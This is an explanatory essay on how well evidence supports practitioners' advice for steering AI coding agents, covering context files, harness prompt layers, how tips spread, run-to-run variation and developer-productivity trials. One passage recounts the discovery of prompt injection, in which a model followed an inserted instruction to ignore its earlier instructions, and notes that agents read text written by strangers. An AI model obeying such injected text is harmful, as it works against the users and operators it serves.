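# How good is the evidence behind practitioners' advice on steering AI agents?

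## What counts as folk knowledge about steering AI agents, and what would count as evidence for it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a file editor. The most familiar kind is the coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which reads a software project, edits its files and runs its tests. People who use agents trade advice on how to phrase a request, which standing instructions to write down and how to divide up a job. Much of this is folk knowledge, meaning advice that practitioners pass on because it seemed to work, before or without a controlled test.

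One common piece of advice is to have the agent write a description of your project into a context file, a text file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent receives at the start of each session. Claude Code and Codex CLI both have an /init command that drafts one. Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, a help page for users, puts the effort at about five minutes and says it "pays off permanently". OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends the same command as a starting point for AGENTS.md. Neither company supports the advice with a measurement, and they don't quite agree on what the file should contain. OpenAI recommends including the project's layout. Anthropic's /init draft includes an overview of the project's structure, but Anthropic also documents a clean-up command, /doctor, that proposes cutting directory layouts and architecture overviews because the agent can work them out from the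 code.

More than 60,000 public code repositories already contained a context file by the time *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the description helps. Until then, the support for better results came from individual developers' anecdotes. The vendors may have run tests that they did not publish, but readers of their guides cannot check, which leaves the advice about as well supported as a tip from a forum.

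### What reaches the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, runs its tools and manages its memory. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses. In each turn, the harness sends the model a request, and the model returns either text or a call to a tool, such as a command to run the project's tests. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the next request. Apart from changing settings or switching models, steering an agent means changing some of the text in those requests.

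That text comes in layers, and different people write them.

| Layer | Who writes it | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: general instructions on how to behave | The maker of the harness | With every request |
| Tool definitions: what each tool does and how to call it | The maker, or the supplier of an added tool | With every request |
| Context file | The user or the user's team, often from an agent's draft | At the start of a session |
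| Skill: a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts | The user, a colleague or a third party | Name and description early on, full text when a task calls for it |
| User message | The user | Whenever the user types |
| Tool output: test logs, web pages, the contents of files | Anyone, including strangers | After each tool call |

The user's own words are a small part of what the model receives. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, each in an empty folder with the same 21-character prompt, and intercepted the first request the harness tried to send to the model. For the latest Claude Code release in their collection, that request was 74,078 characters long. Tool definitions made up 77 per cent of it, the system prompt 13 per cent and the user's prompt 0.03 per cent. The description of a single tool, meant for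 jobs that need several agents at once, was longer than all the instruction text outside the tool definitions, although the test prompt had not asked for such a job.

These shares depend on the set-up. Real prompts are longer than 21 characters, an empty folder has no context file, and a first request has no tool output yet. But even a thousand-character prompt would have been little more than one per cent of that request. A user's prompt is sent with tens of thousands of characters that the user did not write and that the interface generally does not show.

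Vendors also keep changing the instructions they give their agents. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions about comments in code had changed five times. In 186 of the 493 releases they captured, the instructions forbade comments unless the user asked for them; later releases told the model to match the density of existing comments. A developer who added "keep comments to a minimum" to a context file during the strict period, and then saw fewer comments, might well have credited the new line for something the vendor's instructions already required. Paixão and colleagues did not measure how much such changes affect what agents do, but an experimenter who reports only the model and their own prompt omits vendor instructions that could affect the results.

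The layer a rule sits in also matters. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, varies the layer: a rule about naming branches can go in a context file or the system prompt, but not in a tool definition. According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message just after the system prompt, and the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. A claim that agents follow a rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the rule was placed and which other instructions accompanied it.

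### Three kinds of advice

Advice on wording prompts covers the message a user types for a single task. Anthropic recommends stating the outcome and leaving the steps to the agent. In its example, the user doesn't tell the agent to open a certain file and add a check on line 42, but explains that the validation step crashes when a user has no email address. OpenAI suggests including four things in a prompt: the goal, the relevant context, the constraints and what must be true before the work counts as done.

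Advice on context files covers what to write down once for use in every session, and how much to write. Anthropic suggests including build and test commands, conventions, hard constraints and known pitfalls, and keeping the file under about 200 lines. Both companies tell users to update the file when the agent makes the same mistake twice, which is sensible but bases a permanent instruction on two bad experiences.

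The remaining advice is about organising work: having the agent plan before it edits, starting a fresh conversation for each task, making the agent test and review its own changes, packaging a routine job as a skill, and handing side jobs to subagents (separate model sessions to which the main agent delegates). This advice is harder to test than a change of wording because a new workflow usually changes several things at once. An agent that plans, reviews and delegates also makes more calls to the model, so some of any gain may come from the extra computing rather than from how the work is organised.

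Advice can move from one of these kinds to another. OpenAI advises users to move a prompting pattern into AGENTS.md once it works, and to turn a repeated workflow into a skill. One person's phrasing can therefore end up in every colleague's sessions without anyone having tested it.

### What "it works" can mean

When people say that an instruction works, they may mean that the agent obeyed it, that the agent finished more tasks, or that the result was safer. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own measurement.

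Obedience, or adherence, means that the agent does what a written instruction says. You can usually check this by reading the record of the agent's actions or the files it changed. The task success rate measures whether tasks go better. It is the share of tasks whose result passes a fixed check, usually a set of software tests. Gloaguen and colleagues count a task as solved only if every test passes. They found that agents followed the instructions in context files well, but the files did not generally raise the success rate.

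Following a rule can even lower an agent's test score. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules and a series of small programming tasks with hidden tests. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One asked for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents kept to the task. Codex CLI added the keys, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0 per cent without the file to 67.7 per cent with it. Anyone who measured only adherence to the rule about keys would have counted this as a success. The result shows that adherence to a rule and test performance can move in opposite directions, but the size of the drop is unreliable because Dhuri ran each combination of agent, task and file only once and wrote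 the tests to favour keeping to the task.

Measuring safety also requires tests in which the agent could do harm. An agent that never gets a chance to delete a database will look careful with or without a warning. Ordinary programming tasks offer few such chances, so the success rate on them, whether it rises or stays flat, doesn't show whether a warning made the agent safer. Even a warning that the agent usually follows cannot guarantee that an action is blocked. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and refers users who must block an action to hooks and permission settings, which apply whatever the model decides. These are forms of technical enforcement, meaning limits that the agent cannot talk or reason its way past, such as a missing permission or a blocked request.

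### From anecdote to replicated study

The weakest evidence is the anecdote, in which a person changed something and liked what happened next. Anecdotes can be detailed and come from very good engineers. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses blog posts, write-ups and one recorded session as its primary data. These come from four programmers, Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, who all had established reputations before coding agents existed. Such accounts are a reasonable way to learn how skilled people work, but a poor way to find out whether a particular habit helps, because a reader cannot see how the same job would have gone without it.

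Many accounts that agree are stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but ten posts may all come from a single incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews both scholarly work and grey literature (blogs, talks, vendor guides and reports published outside scholarly venues). It tags reports of the same incident so that they cannot count as separate confirmation.

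Comparison is stronger evidence than agreement. The simplest comparison is to run a task once with the new instruction and once without it. This proves less than it seems to, because the same agent can succeed and then fail at the same task under the same instructions. This is called run-to-run variation; in Jarmak's phrase, "One run is one draw." A controlled study compares runs with and without one change and holds everything else fixed, including the model, the harness release and the tasks. It needs enough tasks and repeated runs to distinguish the effect of the change from chance. A null result, in which the study detects no effect, may mean that the effect is small or that there were too few runs to detect it.

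The strongest evidence is replication, in which other people repeat the comparison, preferably with other agents and projects. Advice about context files has begun to get this kind of support, since Khatri (2026) ran a second controlled comparison with different tasks. Most advice about agents has much weaker evidence behind it.

Evidence on a high rung is not enough if the study tested something other than the advice. Jarmak therefore grades individual claims, regardless of where the source was published, and sorts the evidence into four groups.

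*Strong evidence* is a controlled comparison, a validated benchmark result or a similarly specific measurement of the claim itself, under stated conditions. For example, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that performance fell by 39 per cent on average when instructions arrived in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. This is strong evidence about simulated conversations. Practitioners also cite it when they advise writing out the agreed requirements and restarting when a long coding session goes astray. The study did not test coding agents with tools and files, so it supports that advice less strongly than it supports the claim about conversations.

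*Directional evidence* supports a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but doesn't establish the whole recommendation, the size of the effect or how far it carries over to other settings. Jarmak puts two company accounts in this group, one from the code-editor maker Cursor and one from the software firm Hightouch. Both describe writing long tool output to files that the agent can consult later, which keeps the conversation short. Neither account is a controlled comparison. One could argue that both belong a group lower, and the line between the two groups looks unclear.

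*Corroborating evidence* consists of case reports, practitioners' accounts and observations that point the same way. It makes a claim plausible without showing how common the effect is. For example, Jarmak supports giving agents a searchable index of a large codebase by citing a 2016 article by Potvin and Levenberg on the navigation tools Google had to build for its enormous repository. The article predates coding agents and compares no alternatives.

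*Null or conflicting evidence* is a result that fails to show the expected effect or seriously limits another claim. The test of context files by Gloaguen and colleagues is an example. Jarmak takes it as a reason to stop assuming that such files help by default, but not to reject them all, because the average effect may be small, or gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others.

Jarmak made the final grading decisions alone and reports no figure for agreement with other graders, but one of the checks is worth reusing. In an audit of twelve grades, Jarmak lowered six because the source showed a hazard or a related result, but not that the recommended remedy worked. Advice about agents often has the same gap. For example, someone shows convincingly that agents lose track of long instructions, then recommends a particular file layout as the cure, and the evidence for the problem gets counted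 as evidence for the layout.

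## Where does the advice come from, and how does it spread?

### Users who got there first

Users found one of the best-known prompting techniques, having a model work through a problem step by step, before researchers described it. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and at first limited direct access, but other people could use a version of it through the text adventure game AI Dungeon. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the independent writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when users asked for the answer outright, but they could get it to solve them by inventing a dialogue in which a character worked through the steps.

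One of these early experiments, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, is still on the discussion forum LessWrong and used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The writer asked GPT-3 how to do it in two steps, corrected its poor explanation of step one, and then used one session to return the first item of the list and another to keep the running total. GPT-3 still had trouble with large sums. The writer shared the logs and thought that any patient reader with a spare hour could reproduce the result. When one reader pasted the opening question into a new game and got a muddled answer, the writer suggested that the reader had given up too quickly.

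On 2 August 2020 AI Dungeon's maker, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), disclosed that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and weaker model. The company did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. It had also tuned its version of GPT-3 on its own data. If the first reply already came from GPT-2 when the reader tried, so did the muddled answer, and the advice to keep going after the first reply was good for a reason that neither person knew.

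Other tips from that summer came from the same kind of trial and error. In the guide *GPT 3*, Gwern reports that arithmetic improved enormously when numbers contained commas, and that a good way to get a plain summary was to write that a second-grader had asked what the passage meant. Researchers later rediscovered the step-by-step technique several times and called it "scratchpad" or "chain of thought". According to Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the paper that introduced the name "chain of thought" came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

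Practitioners were also early to report an important weakness. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 following an instruction, inserted into its prompt, to ignore its earlier instructions. Within days the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Agents read web pages and files written by strangers, so the weakness matters more for them than it did for GPT-3.

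Step-by-step prompting and prompt injection both began as claims that something was possible, and a few good demonstrations are strong evidence for such a claim. In July 2020, Gwern (2020) wrote on Twitter, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Most advice about agents is instead a claim that a habit will improve results on average over many tasks, which no single transcript can show. What users found in 2020 and 2022 is a good reason to listen to practitioners, but a poor reason to accept their advice on something like file layout without testing it.

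### From a post to a default command

Many tips now start with a write-up by a well-known engineer. Linus Ververs and two colleagues at the Freie Universität Berlin relied on such write-ups for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* because they think research on how people use agents lags far behind practice. They chose four programmers, including Willison, who had strong reputations, described real software that others could often inspect, were frank about failures, and declared no ties to tool vendors. Developers probably use similar criteria to decide whose posts to follow. These criteria are sensible for choosing informants, but they don't show that any particular habit of the four programmers improves results.

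A tip becomes easier to pass on once someone puts it in a list. Eisele (2026), in *What Should Go in an AGENTS.md File?*, describes a familiar pattern in which someone shares a context file, announces that "these 21 rules changed everything", and gets many reposts. Eisele thinks the exact number of rules is forgettable and that four provide most of the benefit, including asking when requirements are unclear and leaving unrelated code alone. Eisele offers no test of those four either, and includes a complete AGENTS.md template that readers can paste into a project.

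*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who write context files for code editors built around AI, such as Cursor. Of the 99 respondents, who could choose several answers, 71 had an AI generate rules and then refined them, 48 added a rule when the AI made a mistake, 38 copied rules from other projects or templates and modified them, and 35 wrote rules from scratch. One described their rules as "mainly derived from online sharing and company team research findings". Fewer than one in twenty invited developers ended up in the sample, so the proportions may not hold for developers in general, but copying is clearly an ordinary practice that people readily admit to.

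Much of the content of context files did not begin as a response to an observed failure, although a common picture is that each rule records a lesson from something that went wrong. In the survey, about 78 per cent of respondents named correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing their rules. But when Cai and colleagues then looked at the change histories of such files in 83 public projects, corrections made up only 6 per cent of the 511 changes whose reason they could determine. More than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background. Cai and colleagues suspect that developers remember errors better than routine additions. The two figures also count different things, since a developer who fixes one error and makes fifteen routine additions would fit both.

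At the last stage of the route, advice can spread without anyone deciding to follow it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub and found a context file at the top level of about 6,000. In 15.8 per cent of those, the text still carried traces of an /init command, most often the opening line that Claude Code's version writes. Codex's version leaves only a characteristic set of headings and other tools leave no signature, so the figure mainly measures the reach of one vendor's default. The share was 17.1 per cent among the least popular projects in the census and 9.4 per cent among the most popular.

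Some software adds text to the file without being asked. Zarzycki found blocks of text inserted by frameworks and tools in 93 projects. In 44 of them, the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a warning that the framework might differ from what the model had learned in training. The advice may well be good, but the people whose agents receive it may not have read it, let alone weighed the evidence for it.

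Advice tends to spread without the reasons behind it. Zarzycki estimates that 74 per cent of the directives in these files come without a reason, and that only about one project in nine cites an incident or any evidence in its file. A language model did the classifying, and its topic labels often differed from a human reviewer's, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, someone who copies a rule without its reason cannot tell whether it addresses a problem in their own project or one that a newer model no longer has.

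### How much of the text is copied

The estimates differ widely because researchers have counted different units. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) looked for lines that appeared word for word more than once across their collection of Cursor context files. They found 19,917, or 28.7 per cent of all lines. Projects averaged about 50 duplicated lines, with a standard deviation of 164, which suggests that a few projects had far more than the rest. Checking by hand, they traced some lines to the documentation of software that the project used and others to public template collections such as awesome-cursor-rules. A few files still contained conversational remarks from the language model that had written them.

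Zarzycki used a stricter measure and got a much lower figure. Only 3.4 per cent of projects with a context file shared a paragraph, word for word, with the files of at least two other owners, and about half of those projects also contained text from a generator or tool. One set of general guidelines for coding agents' behaviour appeared in 32 projects. Near-copies of another owner's entire file made up 1.0 per cent.

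These results can both be right. Short lines can match by coincidence, while paragraphs can't, and requiring three owners to share a paragraph is a strict test. Zarzycki also counted only projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), whose maintainers may take more care with their files. Neither method detects reworded advice, and since 71 of 99 surveyed developers refine AI-generated rules, much borrowed advice has probably been reworded by the time it is saved. The counts of identical text are therefore best read as a minimum for how far ideas have spread, with the maximum unknown.

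Skills spread through their own channel, public marketplaces. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) describes a method for detecting copied skills and tool servers there. Copying is a problem for researchers as well as owners, because a benchmark that counts two copies as independent examples contains less evidence than it appears to.

Agents increasingly edit the instructions that agents receive. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5 per cent of the 106,279 changes to context files carried a marker showing that an agent had taken part. The marker doesn't show who thought of the rule, and some tools don't add one, so some AI help goes uncounted. An agent's proposals depend partly on its training text and on the prompt behind a command such as /init. The same advice in a blog, a colleague's project and an agent's draft may therefore come from a single source.

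### How many context files there are

GitHub held roughly 20,000 AGENTS.md files in August 2025 and 1.4 million in November 2026, a 70-fold rise, according to *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, took the earlier figures from saved copies of the front page of agents.md, the format's own website. The page gave "over 20k" from August to early December 2025 and "over 60k" from January 2026. In September and November 2026, Sharma ran the same GitHub code search as the website, leaving out archived projects and forks (copies of a project under another account).

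The curve is based on four data points, two of them rounded figures from the format's promoters. "Over 20k" is a minimum, but even if the true number in August 2025 was 29,000, the growth was still 48-fold. The format was also new then, and almost anything that catches on grows by a large multiple from its first month.

The search counts files, and one project can hold many of them. OpenAI's main repository once had 88. Sharma found that 719,000 of the 1.4 million files were at the top level of a project, where there can be only one, so at least that many projects have an AGENTS.md. Gloaguen and colleagues cite the agents.md website for more than 60,000 *repositories* with a context file, but the website counted files, and the number of repositories was smaller.

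Adding up the formats would inflate the total again, because many CLAUDE.md files have little content of their own. Sharma counted 1.1 million of these files in November. In Zarzycki's census, 2,388 projects had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, and in 1,540 of them the CLAUDE.md only referred the agent to the other file. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern earlier in the year, with 301 of 344 references from CLAUDE.md files to other context files pointing to AGENTS.md.

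Counting context files in a fixed group of projects gives a better idea of how common they have become. Zarzycki found them in 26.3 per cent of popular, active projects and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 with the most stars. Sharma checked the 100 most-starred projects of any kind, accepted more file formats, and counted 47 projects with such a file in September 2026 and 52 in November. The Linux kernel was one of the new ones. At the end of September, however, OpenAI deleted the top-level AGENTS.md and all other local guidance for agents from its own Codex project. Sharma gives no reason for the deletion, and a single case is weak evidence, but OpenAI was advising its users to write such files at the time.

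None of these counts shows that the files help. They show that adding one is cheap and that the tools encourage it.

### What helps a tip to travel

The best-measured influence on how advice spreads is the default output of tools. A command that drafts a context file, or a framework that writes to one, leaves traces that researchers can count, and traces of /init appear in almost one in six context files. These traces are evidence of vendors' reach. Vendors also have a commercial interest in advice that keeps people using their agents, but whether that interest affects which tips they publish is conjecture.

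There is also some evidence linking closeness to the AI community with the use of context files. Zarzycki compared projects that had a context file with projects of similar popularity, in the same programming language, that had no agent instructions. Projects about language models, generative AI or agents made up 27.9 per cent of the adopters and 13.3 per cent of the comparison group. The association weakened but remained after adjusting for age and activity and excluding projects that make tools for agents. This is evidence about who adopts context files, but not about which rules they copy.

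There is much less evidence that novelty, confidence, striking numbers or the author's standing help advice spread. Eisele's remark about the 21 rules is one person's observation that a bold claim with a number in it does well. Gwern published the statistics for the July 2020 tweet quoted above, which went on to say that when GPT-3 failed, "the failure was mine". They appear to show 99,870 views and an engagement rate of 3.6 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for a progress report on a personal project that same month. That fits the idea that a confident general lesson spreads further than news, but the two tweets also differ in topic, usefulness and much else. To isolate the effect of a number or a famous name, someone would have to publish the same tip with and without it.

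A commenter on *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* guessed that the demonstrations most likely to spread would be those in which it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done through the prompt, because they made GPT-3 look most impressive. This too is conjecture. If it is right, people learning from popular examples would struggle to see the human's contribution, which is what they would need to copy.

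### How retelling changes a finding

Users of the message board 4chan discovered step-by-step prompting in July 2020, and Google published its paper in January 2022. After *The Atlantic* covered the story in April 2026, two summaries got both dates wrong, though they kept the lead of more than a year. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* puts the discovery in 2022 and Google's paper in January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* gives 2022 and 2023.

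A wrong result can do more damage to a project than a wrong date. One example comes from the study of context files by Gloaguen and colleagues, who revised their own claim about the files' effect. The abstract on their laboratory's web page has the earlier wording, that context files "generally reduce task success rates". In the revised paper, providing the files "does not generally improve" those rates. Both versions report an increase in running cost of over 20 per cent.

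The statistics in the revised paper support the later statement of no general benefit, but not the earlier claim of harm. With files that an agent had drafted, the average success rate fell by 0.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 2 per cent on the other. The p-values were 0.87 and 0.37, which means that even if the files made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least that large 87 and 37 per cent of the time. The revision was therefore an improvement, but anyone who read only the laboratory's page, or a summary based on it, saw only the stronger claim.

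Sean Lewis made the opposite mistake in a blog post of 21 February 2026. Lewis named Gloaguen as lead author and used almost the same title as the paper, but described a study that does not match it.

| | Lewis's account | The paper by Gloaguen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the study | Anthropic, in February 2025 | ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, in 2026 |
| Who wrote the context files | An Anthropic engineer, at about an hour per project | Coding agents, or the projects' own developers |
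| Number of projects | 39 | 23, in two sets |
| Models tested | Claude only | One from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, one from Alibaba's Qwen series |
| Success rate | Up from 54.3 to 61.3 per cent | No significant change from having a file |
| Cost | Describes the file as "zero-cost"; gives no running costs | Running cost up by over 20 per cent |
| Describing the project's structure | High impact | Overviews did not help |

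The revised paper does contain a gain of 7 per cent, but it is for files written by developers compared with files written by agents. Lewis's 7 points might have come from there, or the match might be a coincidence. Nothing in the paper corresponds to the hour-long writing sessions, the 39 projects or the ranking of sections by impact.

The post is instructive because it looks careful. Lewis explains the difference between per cent and percentage points and lists five cautions, including that an Anthropic engineer may be unusually good at writing for Claude. That would be a good objection if the study were as Lewis describes it. Readers who judge a summary by whether it gives precise figures and discusses limits would have found both here. The only reliable check was to open the paper, where the first page gives the researchers' employers and the main result.

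Lewis also bases advice on the mistaken result, calling writing an AGENTS.md one of the best investments available and supplying a template "based on paper's findings" that marks testing as the most important section. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out agent-drafted files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's README, its general introduction, doesn't already cover. Anyone who copied the template would have had a fuller file than the researchers advise, with their paper cited as the reason for it. It is unknown how many people did so, and one blog cannot show how often summaries are this badly wrong.

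Later researchers reported the study more faithfully. Cai and colleagues write that agent-drafted files did not consistently improve success and that human-written ones brought only marginal gains, and Zarzycki calls the value of such files contested. The blog post appeared in the same month as the study, and these papers came out months later.

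## Why can honest experience mislead, and what does a fair test need?

Even an honest, accurate first-hand report can lead to wrong advice. Suppose a developer adds a line to a context file, sees the agent do better and describes exactly what happened. The line may still have had no effect on the agent's performance.

### The same agent on the same task

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when the same test is repeated. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each solution. It combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination on the full set ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. One of the randomness settings was temperature zero,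 which in theory should make a model repeat itself exactly. Scores varied about as much at that setting, partly because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change the model's next word.

A tiny difference can decide the outcome. In two of these runs, the same model worked on the same task in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its output were identical, but then it wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. If a developer had added the instruction "explore the code before editing" between the two runs, the success would have looked like strong evidence that the instruction worked.

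Overall scores across many tasks hide most of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 test scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the testers reset the software before each run. People who try a tip on today's bug see results from only one task, where the variation is largest.

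### Five runs each way

Suppose an agent succeeds at a kind of task half the time and a tip makes no difference. A careful developer runs the agent five times without the tip and five times with it. The useless tip looks better about 38 per cent of the time, and it leads by two or more successes about 17 per cent of the time. The two sets tie in 252 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or about 25 per cent, and the tip looks worse as often as it looks better.

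Suppose the developer tests ten useless tips in this way, with five fresh baseline runs for each. The chance that at least one looks better is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.623^10), and on average nearly four will. Reusing one set of baseline runs for all ten lowers that chance to 82 per cent, but if those runs happen to go badly, most of the tips will look good at once.

The same arithmetic applies when many people test one tip. If 1,000 developers each run the five-against-five comparison on a useless tip, about 377 will see an improvement, 377 will see a decline and 246 will see a tie. People seldom post about a tip that did nothing. If only the first group posts, readers will find 377 independent, truthful reports of success, with an average gain of 33 percentage points. So the number of people who report success is poor evidence unless we also know how many tried the tip and said nothing.

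Selection can also happen within one person's work. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent on all five. If someone reruns the agent until it succeeds and then shares that transcript, a reader who copies the set-up and runs it once will succeed less often than the transcript suggests.

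### Trying a tip after a bad run

People usually look for advice when something has just gone wrong. Suppose the same agent, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, succeeds only once in five runs. The developer adds a useless tip and runs the agent five more times. The second set has an 81 per cent chance of being better, simply because the first set was unusually bad. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

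Experience also misleads people who try one tip after another until something works. If an agent succeeds half the time anyway, there is an 88 per cent chance that it will succeed at least once while they try three useless tips, and they will credit whichever tip they tried just before the success.

In a single run of Jarmak's own evaluation tool, one configuration of an agent led the baseline configuration by 0.054 across five tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and both scored 0.800 on that task every time. The apparent advantage had come from one unusually low baseline score.

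### Changes that come with the tip

A developer who tries a tip after an agent fails usually changes other things too. They may start a fresh conversation, describe the bug more clearly and switch to a stronger model. A second attempt also raises the chance of success by itself. If two independent attempts each succeed half the time, at least one will succeed 75 per cent of the time. A workflow that includes a second try will therefore look effective whatever else it contains.

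Adding one paragraph to a prompt changes both what the agent has been told and how much text it has to read. Jarmak warns that deleting a skill likewise removes guidance and shortens the prompt at the same time. An improvement after a rewrite could also come from the new layout. Jarmak cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that preserved the meaning shifted accuracy by a median of 7.5 points. Most of their tasks were simple classification, so the figure may be quite different for agents.

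Some changes are outside the user's control, such as a vendor's update between Monday's baseline and Thursday's test. The user can fix this by alternating runs with and without the tip, so that an update affects both about equally. Adding more runs won't fix it if all the baseline runs come first.

### What developers felt and what a trial measured

The best evidence that users misjudge the benefit of AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could,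 they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the tasks before the coin flip prevented anyone from making AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval (the range of effects that the data support reasonably well) ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

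The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which they could not observe because nobody does the same task twice from scratch. People who judge a prompting tip have the same problem. A tip probably has a smaller effect than having AI at all, so I expect its effect to be even harder to notice, although the trial did not test this.

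The slowdown is out of date. The first trial measured it in a small group of developers using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew very well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Among the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These are METR's current estimates of AI's effect on developers' working time, and both intervals include no change.

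METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

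Any estimate of how much this selection matters depends on guesses about the missing tasks and people. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect and finds a 20 per cent speed-up. That is a useful indication of how large a speed-up strong selection could hide, but its author does not offer it as a best guess.

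Self-reports remain far more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67 per cent less time per task. The survey and the trial covered different people and different work, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap between their results. Some of the reported speed may also come from tasks that people would not have bothered to do without AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

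METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. For the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took the others eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't update the estimates that compare working with and without AI. But researchers could test a tip the same way, by giving it to a random half of the participants.

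### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and you want to know whether a tip raises this to 70 per cent. A common convention allows a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and asks for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For independent runs, the number needed in each arm (with the tip and without it) is approximately

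n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 runs per arm. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

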